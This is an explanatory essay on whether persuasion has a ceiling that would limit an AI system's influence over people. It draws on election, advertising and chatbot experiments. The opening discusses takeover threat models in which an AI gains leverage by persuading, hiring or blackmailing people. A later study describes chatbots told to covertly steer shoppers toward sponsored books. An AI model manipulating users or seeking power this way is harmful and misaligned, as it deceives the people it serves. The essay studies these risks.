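# Does persuasion have a ceiling that limits an intelligent agent's power over people?

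## What is the claim that persuasion has a ceiling?

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, without force. Some researchers worry that an AI system with goals of its own could gain power over people. In many of their scenarios, the system begins by getting people to do things for it, such as open a network connection, run a laboratory procedure or support a law. Social leverage is the power an agent gains in this way.

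A common claim is that people are hard to persuade. On this view, persuasion has a ceiling, a level of influence that more skill or intelligence cannot exceed, and good human persuaders are already close to it. A machine far more intelligent than any person might then win every argument but gain little extra influence.

### The argument and who makes it

One early version comes from the web developer Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk *Superintelligence*. Cegłowski imagines that the physicist Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can model this one's behaviour, but if the cat does not want to go in, he cannot talk it in, even if he spends his whole career studying what motivates cats. Cegłowski puts a new AI system in Hawking's position. It has no body, sits on a server, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He adds that a very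 wide gap in intelligence might be a handicap, since such a mind might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat.

In the same talk, Cegłowski gives a better reason than the cat example to expect people to resist persuasion. He describes himself as very easy to persuade, and says late-night radio programmes about UFOs used to leave him frightened on the drive home. People like him can protect themselves by paying attention to who is speaking and in what setting. If visitors in robes made a case for the coming of a UFO that he could not refute, he should still notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He takes the idea from the writer Scott Alexander, who read a series of crackpot histories, found each one convincing, saw that they contradicted one another, and stopped trusting his own feeling of conviction. A listener who does the same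 can fail to refute an argument and still not change his mind.

The most precise statement of the claim is a prediction by two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from inherent randomness and which no amount of skill can remove. They think trained humans already perform near that limit in forecasting and persuasion, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They complain that tests of AI persuasion often measure only whether people now believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or whether they will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems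 now do better than expert humans in controlled text conversations, but the prediction about acts against self-interest is still open.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the case for AI catastrophe, two of which are relevant to persuasion. The first is trust. People cannot check what an AI system values or how it will behave, so they have a reason to prefer a human for a job even when the system performs as well. Grace is writing about employment, but suspicion of a speaker's motives should weaken persuasion too. The second is headroom, the room for improvement above human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a competent human already plays it perfectly. In a contest, an AI system can beat every human and still gain no more from it than humans did, because the other side improves as well. For example, much better advertisements soon meet "much better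 immune responses", and brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers.

She does not commit to a low ceiling, and she guesses that there is a lot of headroom across tasks in general. In one scenario she sketches, AI systems own no property and receive no pay, but speak so movingly about their own oppression that people may at any time willingly hand them power. This is prevented mainly by everybody understanding what the AIs are after, which is a much more fragile protection than a limit built into human psychology.

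Put together, the optimist's reasoning runs as follows:

1. An AI system starts without a body, money or legal standing, so it has to work through people.
2. People resist attempts to talk them into things they do not want to do.
3. Because they resist, even the best persuaders have small effects, and extra skill adds almost nothing.
4. Superior rhetoric therefore buys an AI system little control.

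### The replies

Matthew Gray answered Cegłowski in January 2017 on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, he disputes that the lack of a body matters much. An agent with an internet connection can trade shares, hire freelancers, make phone calls and rent computers, and it can pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. Gray also argues that humans, unlike cats, cooperate and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a text channel with no physical threat behind it gives an agent far more influence over a person than over a cat.

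This refutes the analogy but leaves open the size of the effect. A person may be much easier to persuade than a cat, yet a good salesman may persuade that person nearly as well as a superintelligence could. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, addresses this point. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that someone who had only ever seen one village could not have predicted Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, that record-holders in a field tend to be surpassed, and that evolution on the savanna had no need to produce the best possible performer.

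That last argument may apply less well to persuasion than to most skills. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that persuading others has helped people reproduce for a very long time, which is hardly true of mathematics, so selection may have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion. The commenter then partly retracts the point, because language models already argue fairly well. Neither side's evolutionary argument establishes where the ceiling is. The post itself disputes the optimist's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a slight edge in persuasion is enough.

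Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast against a low ceiling. In a social media post in October 2023, he said he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and warned of "very strange outcomes", but gave no argument (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Two years later, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025), he was more worried about AI systems persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

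Whether Altman's forecast has come true depends on what counts as superhuman persuasion, which here means persuading better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, distinguishes the typical professional from the peak human, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. Beating recruited experts in a text chat is evidence about text chats, a format Clinton would not choose.

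### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

Gray replies that it is easier to persuade "(or hire, blackmail, etc.)" a person than a cat. Hiring and blackmail are also ways of getting people to act, but they are different from persuasion and have to be kept separate from it when assessing whether persuasion has a ceiling.

Suppose a man wants his neighbour to cut down a tree that shades his garden. If he shows her a surveyor's report that the roots are damaging her drains, that is persuasion by reasons. If he fakes the report, that is manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment instead of giving them reasons. If he threatens to tell her employer an embarrassing secret unless the tree comes down, that is coercion. If he offers her £300, that is trade.

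Researchers define persuasion slightly differently. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word for any influence that a person could in theory resist. This includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. It excludes coercion, which offers "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of injury. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving reasons that the listener can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The wider definition suits a question about ceilings better, since an agent seeking power would have no reason to limit itself to honest argument. Rational persuasion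 and manipulation also mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

If persuasion includes coercion and trade, the ceiling claim is trivially false. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, another LessWrong post, concludes that the most effective persuasion is to bribe or blackmail people and convince them that the offer or threat is real. Anyone with enough money can do that, up to the limit of their budget. The post also shows why a ceiling on persuasion without coercion or trade would not cap social leverage. An agent that cannot change a clerk's opinions may still be able to pay the clerk, and it needs only enough persuasive skill to make its promise believable.

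### Five quantities that could have a ceiling

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for limits on different things.

| Quantity | What it measures | What a ceiling on it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | How far one conversation moves one person | Better arguments stop producing larger shifts |
| Reach | The share of intended targets who take in the message | Most people never read or hear it, however good it is |
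| Durability | The share of the effect that remains weeks or months later | Opinions drift back whatever the persuader did |
| Action | Whether people act on the change, especially at a cost | Survey answers move and conduct does not |
| Number of people needed | How many converts the persuader's goal requires | The goal takes more converts than any persuader can win |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a report on large experiments, raises the possibility of "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", which would limit the effect of a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems beat human experts in studies, but argues that their reach is limited because people in ordinary life don't give their attention as readily as volunteers in an experiment. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by political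 scientists, makes a claim about both reach and durability. It argues that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting change in public opinion at scale will stay difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about action. These claims are compatible, but any one of them could be right without the others.

Reach and persuasiveness also multiply. As an invented example, suppose 2 in every 100 people who receive a chatbot's message go through with the conversation, and 5 in every 100 of those change their vote. The chatbot then wins one vote per 1,000 people contacted. Doubling its persuasiveness in conversation wins two, so low reach limits the total in an election almost regardless of eloquence. But the same rate may be enough if the goal is to find one employee among 1,000 who will hand over a password.

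### How researchers measure an effect

To measure a message's effect, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without it, so they assign people to groups at random. The treated group gets the message, and the control group gets nothing or a conversation on an unrelated topic. In a large enough sample, the groups differ on average only in that respect, and the effect is the gap between their average answers. Comparing people who chose to hear the message with people who didn't is misleading, because those who chose it were probably more sympathetic to begin with. Asking people before and after is better, but news or the act of answering questions can also change their opinions.

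In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

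Researchers usually report such results in percentage points, which can mean either a difference between averages on a 0–100 scale or a difference in the share of people who do something, such as vote. To compare studies that use different scales, they divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 4-point shift is 0.16 standard deviations, the same as a 0.24-point shift on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

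The same average shift on an opinion scale can lead different numbers of people to change sides. Suppose three towns, each with 1,000 voters, are about to vote on a new bypass. Every voter has a position from 0 to 100 and votes yes if it is above 50. In each town, a campaign raises the average position by 4 points.

- In the first town opinion has hardened. 490 people stand at 15, 500 at 85 and only 10 at 48. Everyone moves up 4 points, the 10 waverers cross the line, and the yes vote goes from 50% to 51%.
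- In the second town few people have thought about the bypass. 300 stand at 30, 400 at 48 and 300 at 70. The same 4 points carry 400 people across, and the yes vote goes from 30% to 70%.
- In the third town 950 people do not move at all, while 50 go from 10 to 90. The average again rises by 4 points, and the yes vote by 5 percentage points.

Real opinions usually lie between these extremes. If positions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, shifting every voter 4 points toward yes moves about 6 in 100 voters from no to yes.

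The third town is a problem for anyone who infers small influence from a small average. Its 50 converts moved from firm opposition to firm support, but a study that published only the average would report the same 4 points for this town as for the one where 10 waverers changed sides.

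## How much do political campaigns change minds?

Researchers have studied persuasion longest in elections, and they usually find that campaigns convert few voters. This finding is probably the best evidence for a ceiling on the effect of a single message, so it matters exactly what the studies compared.

### From the Columbia studies to field experiments

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his Columbia University colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed the same 600 people seven times, so they could track changes in individuals as well as in the totals. *Panelové šetření* (Jeřábek 2000), a Czech account of the study, reports that about half the voters had chosen a party by May and never wavered. Another 28% began undecided and then settled on a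 party, 15% left their first choice and came back to it, and only 8% moved from one party to the other.

Even undecided voters were fairly predictable from a few facts about their social background. About two thirds of those whose background suggested they would favour the Republicans ended up voting Republican, and about three quarters of those expected to favour the Democrats voted Democratic. Lazarsfeld concluded that campaigns mostly bring out leanings that people already have. The people who did switch tended to have little interest in the election and to feel conflicting pressures from those around them, and few were thoughtful listeners won over by argument.

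Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, traces the doctrine of "minimal effects" to the Columbia studies and calls the state of media research "one of the most notable embarrassments of modern social science". He thinks poor measurement hid some of the media's influence. In a panel of 758 Americans interviewed three times during the 1980 campaign, he estimated that about 40% of the variation in most political opinions was random noise. After he corrected for it, full exposure to television network news moved overall ratings of the candidates by about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and approval of President Carter's performance by about 6. Newspapers had roughly half that effect. Without the correction, he would have missed as much as half of the media effects. Bartels did not randomly assign people to news exposure, so heavy news viewers may differ from other people in ways he could not adjust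 for.

Randomised studies brought the estimates back down. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 American field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, nine of them their own. In general elections, where candidates of rival parties face each other, their best guess was that contact in the last two months before election day persuades about 1 voter in 800. They thought the evidence allowed for at most 1 in 175.

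Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, a group that sends canvassers to voters' doors. The group first recruited voters by mail to online surveys on dozens of topics, so that nobody would connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on all these voters' doors and gave a random half a pitch for a candidate and the rest an unrelated message. The comparison included only people who had opened the door, so everyone in the treated group had met a canvasser in person. In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a shift above 2 percentage points unlikely. The group was competent, since its visits raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points and it had changed votes in other kinds of contest.

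Advertisements did only slightly better, even when people were assigned to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) reports 59 survey experiments on 34,000 Americans, run between March and November 2016. Each week the researchers randomly assigned people to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock still thinks effects of this size could decide a close election.

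A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people, so Coppock and colleagues looked for groups that responded more strongly. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded alike, as did people in contested and safe states, and attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. This is good evidence against ads working well on one party and backfiring on another. It is weaker evidence against a small minority being far more persuadable than the average person, because if 2% of every group were highly persuadable, the group averages would still look the same.

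### Why the effects are small

Kalla and Broockman attribute the limits of campaign persuasion mainly to party loyalty. Most Americans' views now match their party's, so a campaign can say little that would make them vote for the other side, and anyone in doubt can go by the party label on the ballot. If that is right, persuasion should work better where the label doesn't help voters choose. Results from ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a law, support this, with contact moving votes by about 3.2 percentage points on average. In primaries, where members of one party compete for its nomination, the average was about 4.5 points, but it rests on seven estimates and the margin of error includes zero. Working America's canvass for a candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support by about 11 points a week after the visits. The estimate for the last week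 of the campaign was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to be sure of.

The advertising experiments fit this account less well. Independents were no easier to move than partisans. General-election advertisements moved opinions of candidates slightly more than primary ones, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, although that difference could be chance. (The figure is the one in the paper's later *Errata*, which correct eight numbers and leave the conclusions alone.)

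Inattention is another common explanation, and it surely limits the reach of ordinary campaign material. It cannot explain the results above, because canvassers spoke to people face to face and the advertising experiments put the message on participants' screens. Voters may instead have already heard everything they care to know. Bartels's model of opinion shows how this would work. He treats a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion and the new message:

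new opinion = (weight of old opinion × old opinion + weight of message × message) ÷ (sum of the weights)

The formula weights the old opinion and the new message by how much information lies behind each. Suppose a voter rates a candidate 40 out of 100 after absorbing 99 equally informative messages. One more message, which on its own would justify a rating of 90, moves her to 40.5. If her 40 had rested on only four messages, the same new one would move her to 50. Bartels uses the formula as an accounting device and leaves open whether people really reason this way, but it explains why opinions of a well-known candidate are hard to change, however skilled the persuader.

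Campaigns also have limited influence because their effects fade. In Kalla and Broockman's Ohio experiment, a canvass in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. The effect was gone when they surveyed the same voters close to election day, and the same canvass repeated in the autumn had no effect even at first. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by 5.4 points many months before the election, but the gain disappeared within a week. Mailers in state legislative races produced a smaller initial gain of 3 points, which also disappeared.

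Opinion does move during a campaign. Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, recall that Michael Dukakis once led the 1988 presidential polls by 17 points and lost by 8. Yet political scientists can predict presidential election results from information available beforehand. Finkel (1993), in *Reexamining the "Minimal Effects" Model in Recent Presidential Campaigns*, found that party loyalty and views of the president, measured before the party conventions, could account for the overwhelming majority of votes in 1980. Bartels, in *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*, reconciles the two facts by arguing that campaigns bring voting intentions into line with people's existing leanings and with political conditions. On this view, a campaign can change many people's voting intentions, but only toward the choice that those leanings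 and conditions already favored.

### Exceptions

A few general-election campaigns did change votes close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position but did not know that their Republican senator was not consistently on their side. Mailers telling them so shifted votes by nearly 4 points. In 2016, Working America used early experiments to learn which voters responded, then concentrated on them. A Scholars Strategy Network summary (2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting would have. That estimate depends on stronger assumptions than a randomised trial does, and Kalla and Broockman warn that all such exceptions could be flukes.

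They also describe a case where an average would have misled. In North Carolina, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers increased support for his opponent among Black voters and reduced it among white voters. Nobody at the group had predicted this before running the experiment, and the group then took many white voters off its list. A persuader who can test messages on many people and see who responds has an advantage over an equally eloquent one who relies on intuition.

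The best-known exception is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks questions, listens, and invites people to connect the issue to their own lives. Kalla and Broockman tested it in Miami in an experiment published in 2016. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Among the 501 people who came to the door, those who had this conversation later felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people, on a 0–100 scale, than those who had talked about recycling. The difference lasted for at least three months. For comparison, Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

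The effect on policy views was smaller and took longer to appear. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups equally supported a law against discrimination. Once the survey included a definition of "transgender", the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. Everyone then saw a hostile advertisement. It lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and the advertisement's effect had worn off by the last survey. So effects can survive a reply from the other side, although in 2015 many people had heard much less about transgender rights than about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

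Long exposure to a one-sided source is harder to study because people choose their own newspapers and channels, so researchers have looked for cases where something else made the choice for them. After the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, *The Sun*, a strongly Eurosceptic tabloid, printed false accusations against Liverpool supporters, and much of Merseyside stopped buying it. Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof compared attitudes there with the rest of England over three decades and found that the boycott made people more favourable to the European Union, chiefly working-class voters and those who grew up during the boycott. The evidence is limited because Merseyside is a single region and may have diverged for other reasons.

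Between 1996 and 2000, some American cable companies added the new conservative channel Fox News and others did not. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared thousands of towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than elsewhere. Relatively few people watched it, so this small shift implies that Fox News persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one measures the audience.

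### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

*New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects* (Iyengar and Simon, 2000) argues that the messages in most campaigns offset each other, so researchers should see clear effects only when one side has much more money or skill than the other. Presidential elections are rarely that uneven. If both sides persuade equally well, the polls barely move and each campaign appears to have little effect.

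Kalla and Broockman reply that this objection does not apply to their experiments, because a rival who does not know which voters are in the treated group cannot aim a response at them alone. They are right that such a response cannot explain their finding of zero effect. But a randomised trial of this kind measures what one more contact adds to the rest of the campaign, and that can be tiny even when the whole campaign has a large effect.

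Bartels's formula shows how a campaign's total effect can be much larger than the effect of one more message. Suppose the voter whose position of 40 rests on 99 messages receives 99 more from one campaign, each pointing to 90, and 99 from its rival, each pointing to 10. She ends at about 47. A trial that gave her one more message from the first campaign would find a shift of about 0.15 points, which would look like proof that the campaign was useless. Yet if that campaign had stayed silent, the rival would have moved her to 25, so the campaign's messages raised her final position by about 22 points. The example is generous to campaigns, because a repeated message surely carries less new information each time.

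Kalla and Broockman concede that many effects too small to detect could add up, and suggest testing this by randomising whole campaign strategies across districts. They also checked whether other canvassing had already saturated voters, and found that most voters in their studies had received no other persuasive visit at home, though they had still lived through months of news coverage and advertising.

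The experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election have a similar limit. One set switched random groups of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. This considerably changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In another, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of random groups drawn from some 37,000 Facebook and 26,000 Instagram users, and found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. The experiment removed both sides' advertisements, and users still had television, friends and the rest of the internet, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if only one side could speak.

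According to Jeřábek, Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought in the 1940s that people need to hear from their own side to hold on to their views, and that opposition parties were therefore in particular danger where one party monopolised the main media.

Persuasion also had limited effects in the uncontested and lightly contested cases. In the studies above, the gains from short contacts run from about 3 points on ballot measures to 11 in the Philadelphia primary, and even the highest estimate for Fox News leaves most of its viewers' votes unchanged. These effects are still many times larger than the 1 voter in 800 for general elections, where people choose between two famous candidates, with party labels, in the last weeks of a campaign. Someone deciding whether to approve an invoice or share a file has no party label to go by and has probably heard no campaign on either side. Workplace rules,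 self-interest or suspicion may lead them to refuse, but the campaign experiments did not measure how well these protect people.

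## What do the returns on advertising show?

Companies spend heavily on advertising, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that messages rarely change anyone. The marketing research firm WARC forecasts that advertisers worldwide will spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). WPP Media and Madison & Wall both expect growth of 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

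The two main explanations are that an advertisement can be profitable even if it changes the behaviour of almost nobody who sees it, and that most firms cannot tell whether their advertisements are profitable.

### Paying for itself with one buyer in 6,000

In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the economists Lewis and Rao (2013) consider an online advertisement that costs half a cent to show to one person, where each extra sale earns $30 in profit. Showing it to 6,000 people costs $30, so it pays for itself if one of them buys because of it and the other 5,999 ignore it. At Kalla and Broockman's general-election rate of 1 voter in 800, it would earn back seven and a half times its cost, though a canvasser's visit costs far more than half a cent.

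Suppose the firm wants to check whether the advertisement works. It shows the advertisement to a million people, at a cost of $5,000, and withholds it from another million. To break even, it needs about 167 extra sales. If 1 person in 100 would have bought the product anyway, each group will make about 10,000 purchases, and two groups of that size typically differ by about 140 purchases by chance, so an effect of 167 is hard to detect. For the break-even effect to be three times the typical chance difference, the firm would need about 6.4 million people in each group.

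Real sales are noisier than this, because customers also differ in how much they spend. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo, at a total cost of $2.8 million. In a typical retail campaign, the firm spent 14 cents per person on advertising, and the average person spent $7 in its shops over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. If half of each sale is profit, a healthy 25% return on the advertising requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. An experiment on 2 million people would detect those 35 cents about 95% of the time, but one on 200,000 would detect them only 26% of the time.

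Detecting an effect on sales doesn't tell the firm whether the campaign was profitable. This campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales and returns 25% at 35 cents, so the firm has to detect a difference of 7 cents to tell the two apart. That is a fifth of the 35-cent effect, so it takes 25 times as many people, or about 50 million, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median margin of error on the return was about 50 percentage points either way. Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be easier to study.

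### What happens when researchers run the experiment

Many firms skip the experiment and compare people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. This usually overstates the advertisement's effect, because firms target likely buyers. In the example above, if the people who saw it were already 10% more likely to buy, they would make 1,000 more purchases per million people even without the advertisement, six times the number it needs to break even.

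*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of such errors in 15 American campaigns in which Facebook had withheld the advertisements from a random control group. The paper estimated each campaign's effect again without the control group, adjusting statistically for each user's age, location, activity on the site and a score from Facebook's own targeting system. In half the campaigns, the adjusted estimates of the rise in purchases were wrong by a factor of three, and they were usually too high.

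In the experiments in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), a larger follow-up, the median campaign raised early steps toward a purchase by 28%, intermediate steps by 19%, and the last steps by 6%. That 6% means about 106 people completed the final step for every 100 who would have done so without the campaign. Estimates made without a control group were off by a median of 115, 107 and 62 percentage points, respectively.

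eBay paid for search advertisements that had less effect than they appeared to. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested these advertisements and found no measurable short-term benefit for searches that included the word "eBay". When the company stopped paying, most of the people who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the free link to eBay instead. For other searches, such as the name of a product, eBay switched the advertisements off in some regions and left them on in others. Lewis and Rao report from an earlier version of the study that these advertisements raised sales by an estimated 0.44%, which would mean a loss of 68 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes a profit of up to 16%. New and infrequent customers did respond, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought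 anyway.

Television advertising for familiar brands has similarly small effects. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 large American brands of groceries and household goods between 2010 and 2014. They had no random assignment, but firms buy most television time months ahead and in bulk, so the exact week an advertisement runs in a particular city is partly accidental. They used this variation to estimate the effects. As a check, they compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly the same results.

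Shapiro and colleagues measured elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows from a 1% change in advertising. The median was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A brand with the sample's median advertising budget of $10.5 million a year and median sales of $341 million would gain about $3.4 million in sales by doubling that budget. At a 30% profit margin, that is about $1 million of profit before subtracting the extra $10.5 million spent on advertising. At the same margin, Shapiro and colleagues calculate that the median brand loses 88% of what it spends on advertising in a given week, and that only about a third of brands do better with their present schedule than they would with no television advertising.

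They offer several reasons why firms keep paying. Managers may fear for their jobs if their campaigns turn out to be useless, and many start out believing the conventional view that advertising works, which the data are too noisy to disprove. Some also rely on analyses that do not correct for targeting. Lewis and Rao add that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts, as one would expect if none of them got clear feedback. Advertising budgets are therefore poor evidence that persuasion is powerful.

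The television data give little support to the idea that advertising has small effects because rival advertisements cancel each other out, as rival campaigns may do in elections. If this were the main reason, a brand's sales should fall when its leading competitor advertises more, but the median effect of the competitor's advertising was close to zero. The results varied widely between brands, though, and in some markets firms probably do take customers from each other.

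### Information, reminders and new wants

Economists have long argued over whether advertising informs people or persuades them, where "persuade" means changing what people want. In a broader sense, informing people, changing what they want and reminding them are all persuasion, but each has a different limit.

Suppose a pharmacy starts opening at night and advertises the fact. The advertisement can bring in people nearby who needed a night pharmacy and didn't know there was one, so its effect is limited by how many such people there are and how many see it. Better writing adds almost nothing once they have understood it. A soft-drink advertisement in a hot week is more like a reminder, bringing the drink to mind when people who already like it are thirsty. Its effect is limited by how much they would like to drink anyway, and the company has to keep paying because the reminder wears off.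 An advertisement that makes people want something they had no interest in before has no such obvious limit, and this kind matters most for the claim that skill runs into a ceiling.

The studies above measure mostly the first two. People who type "eBay" into a search engine need neither information nor a reminder, so, unsurprisingly, advertising to them achieved nothing. eBay's new customers did respond, perhaps because they learned something. Most American shoppers already know the 288 brands advertised on television, and Shapiro and colleagues say that their results may not apply to new products. Bartels's model of opinion predicts the same pattern for groceries as for presidential candidates, because one more message adds little to hundreds of earlier ones.

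The advertising studies are good evidence that one more message can do little for a familiar product, but much weaker evidence about requests people have never considered.

### A chatbot in a bookshop

Most advertisements interrupt people who are doing something else, but a shopping assistant talks to people who have come to it for advice, and it decides how to describe the alternatives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested how much difference this makes in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

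The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models of the time, which searched the catalogue and recommended titles.

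The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. In one group it put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, and in the others it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these persuasion groups saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. In another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

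| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

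Choosing at random would have produced 20%, so top placement on the search page did almost nothing. Switching from the search page to a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference either. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another. Only 22% of people in the plain persuasion group reported noticing any bias, but four out of five of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot concealed its aim, the share who noticed fell to 15%.

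The labels and the warning reduced the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which could be chance. With about 400 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a reduction of around 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who were shown them still took a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants read the label as a fact about the book, not as a reason to discount what the chatbot told them.

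In the transcripts, the chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly and explained why they suited the reader, while it added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it disparaged the alternatives more. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its tactics as it went along. It rarely made outright false claims, so a shopper who checked every statement about the recommended book would have found few errors and would not have learned that the chatbot had undersold the others.

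About 39 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page, whereas a display advertisement can be profitable with one extra buyer in 6,000, but the two figures measure different things. The television and Facebook studies measured whether people bought a product in ordinary life, where they could also buy something else or nothing. Salvi and colleagues required everyone to pick a book, asked them not to look anything up elsewhere, and offered them titles that already matched their request. Someone with no strong preference among five suitable novels gives up little by taking the one the chatbot promotes.

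The experiment also included a test closer to the older studies. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1 in cash. About two thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The persuasive chatbot had a large effect on which book people chose, but it did not reliably change the proportion who swapped.

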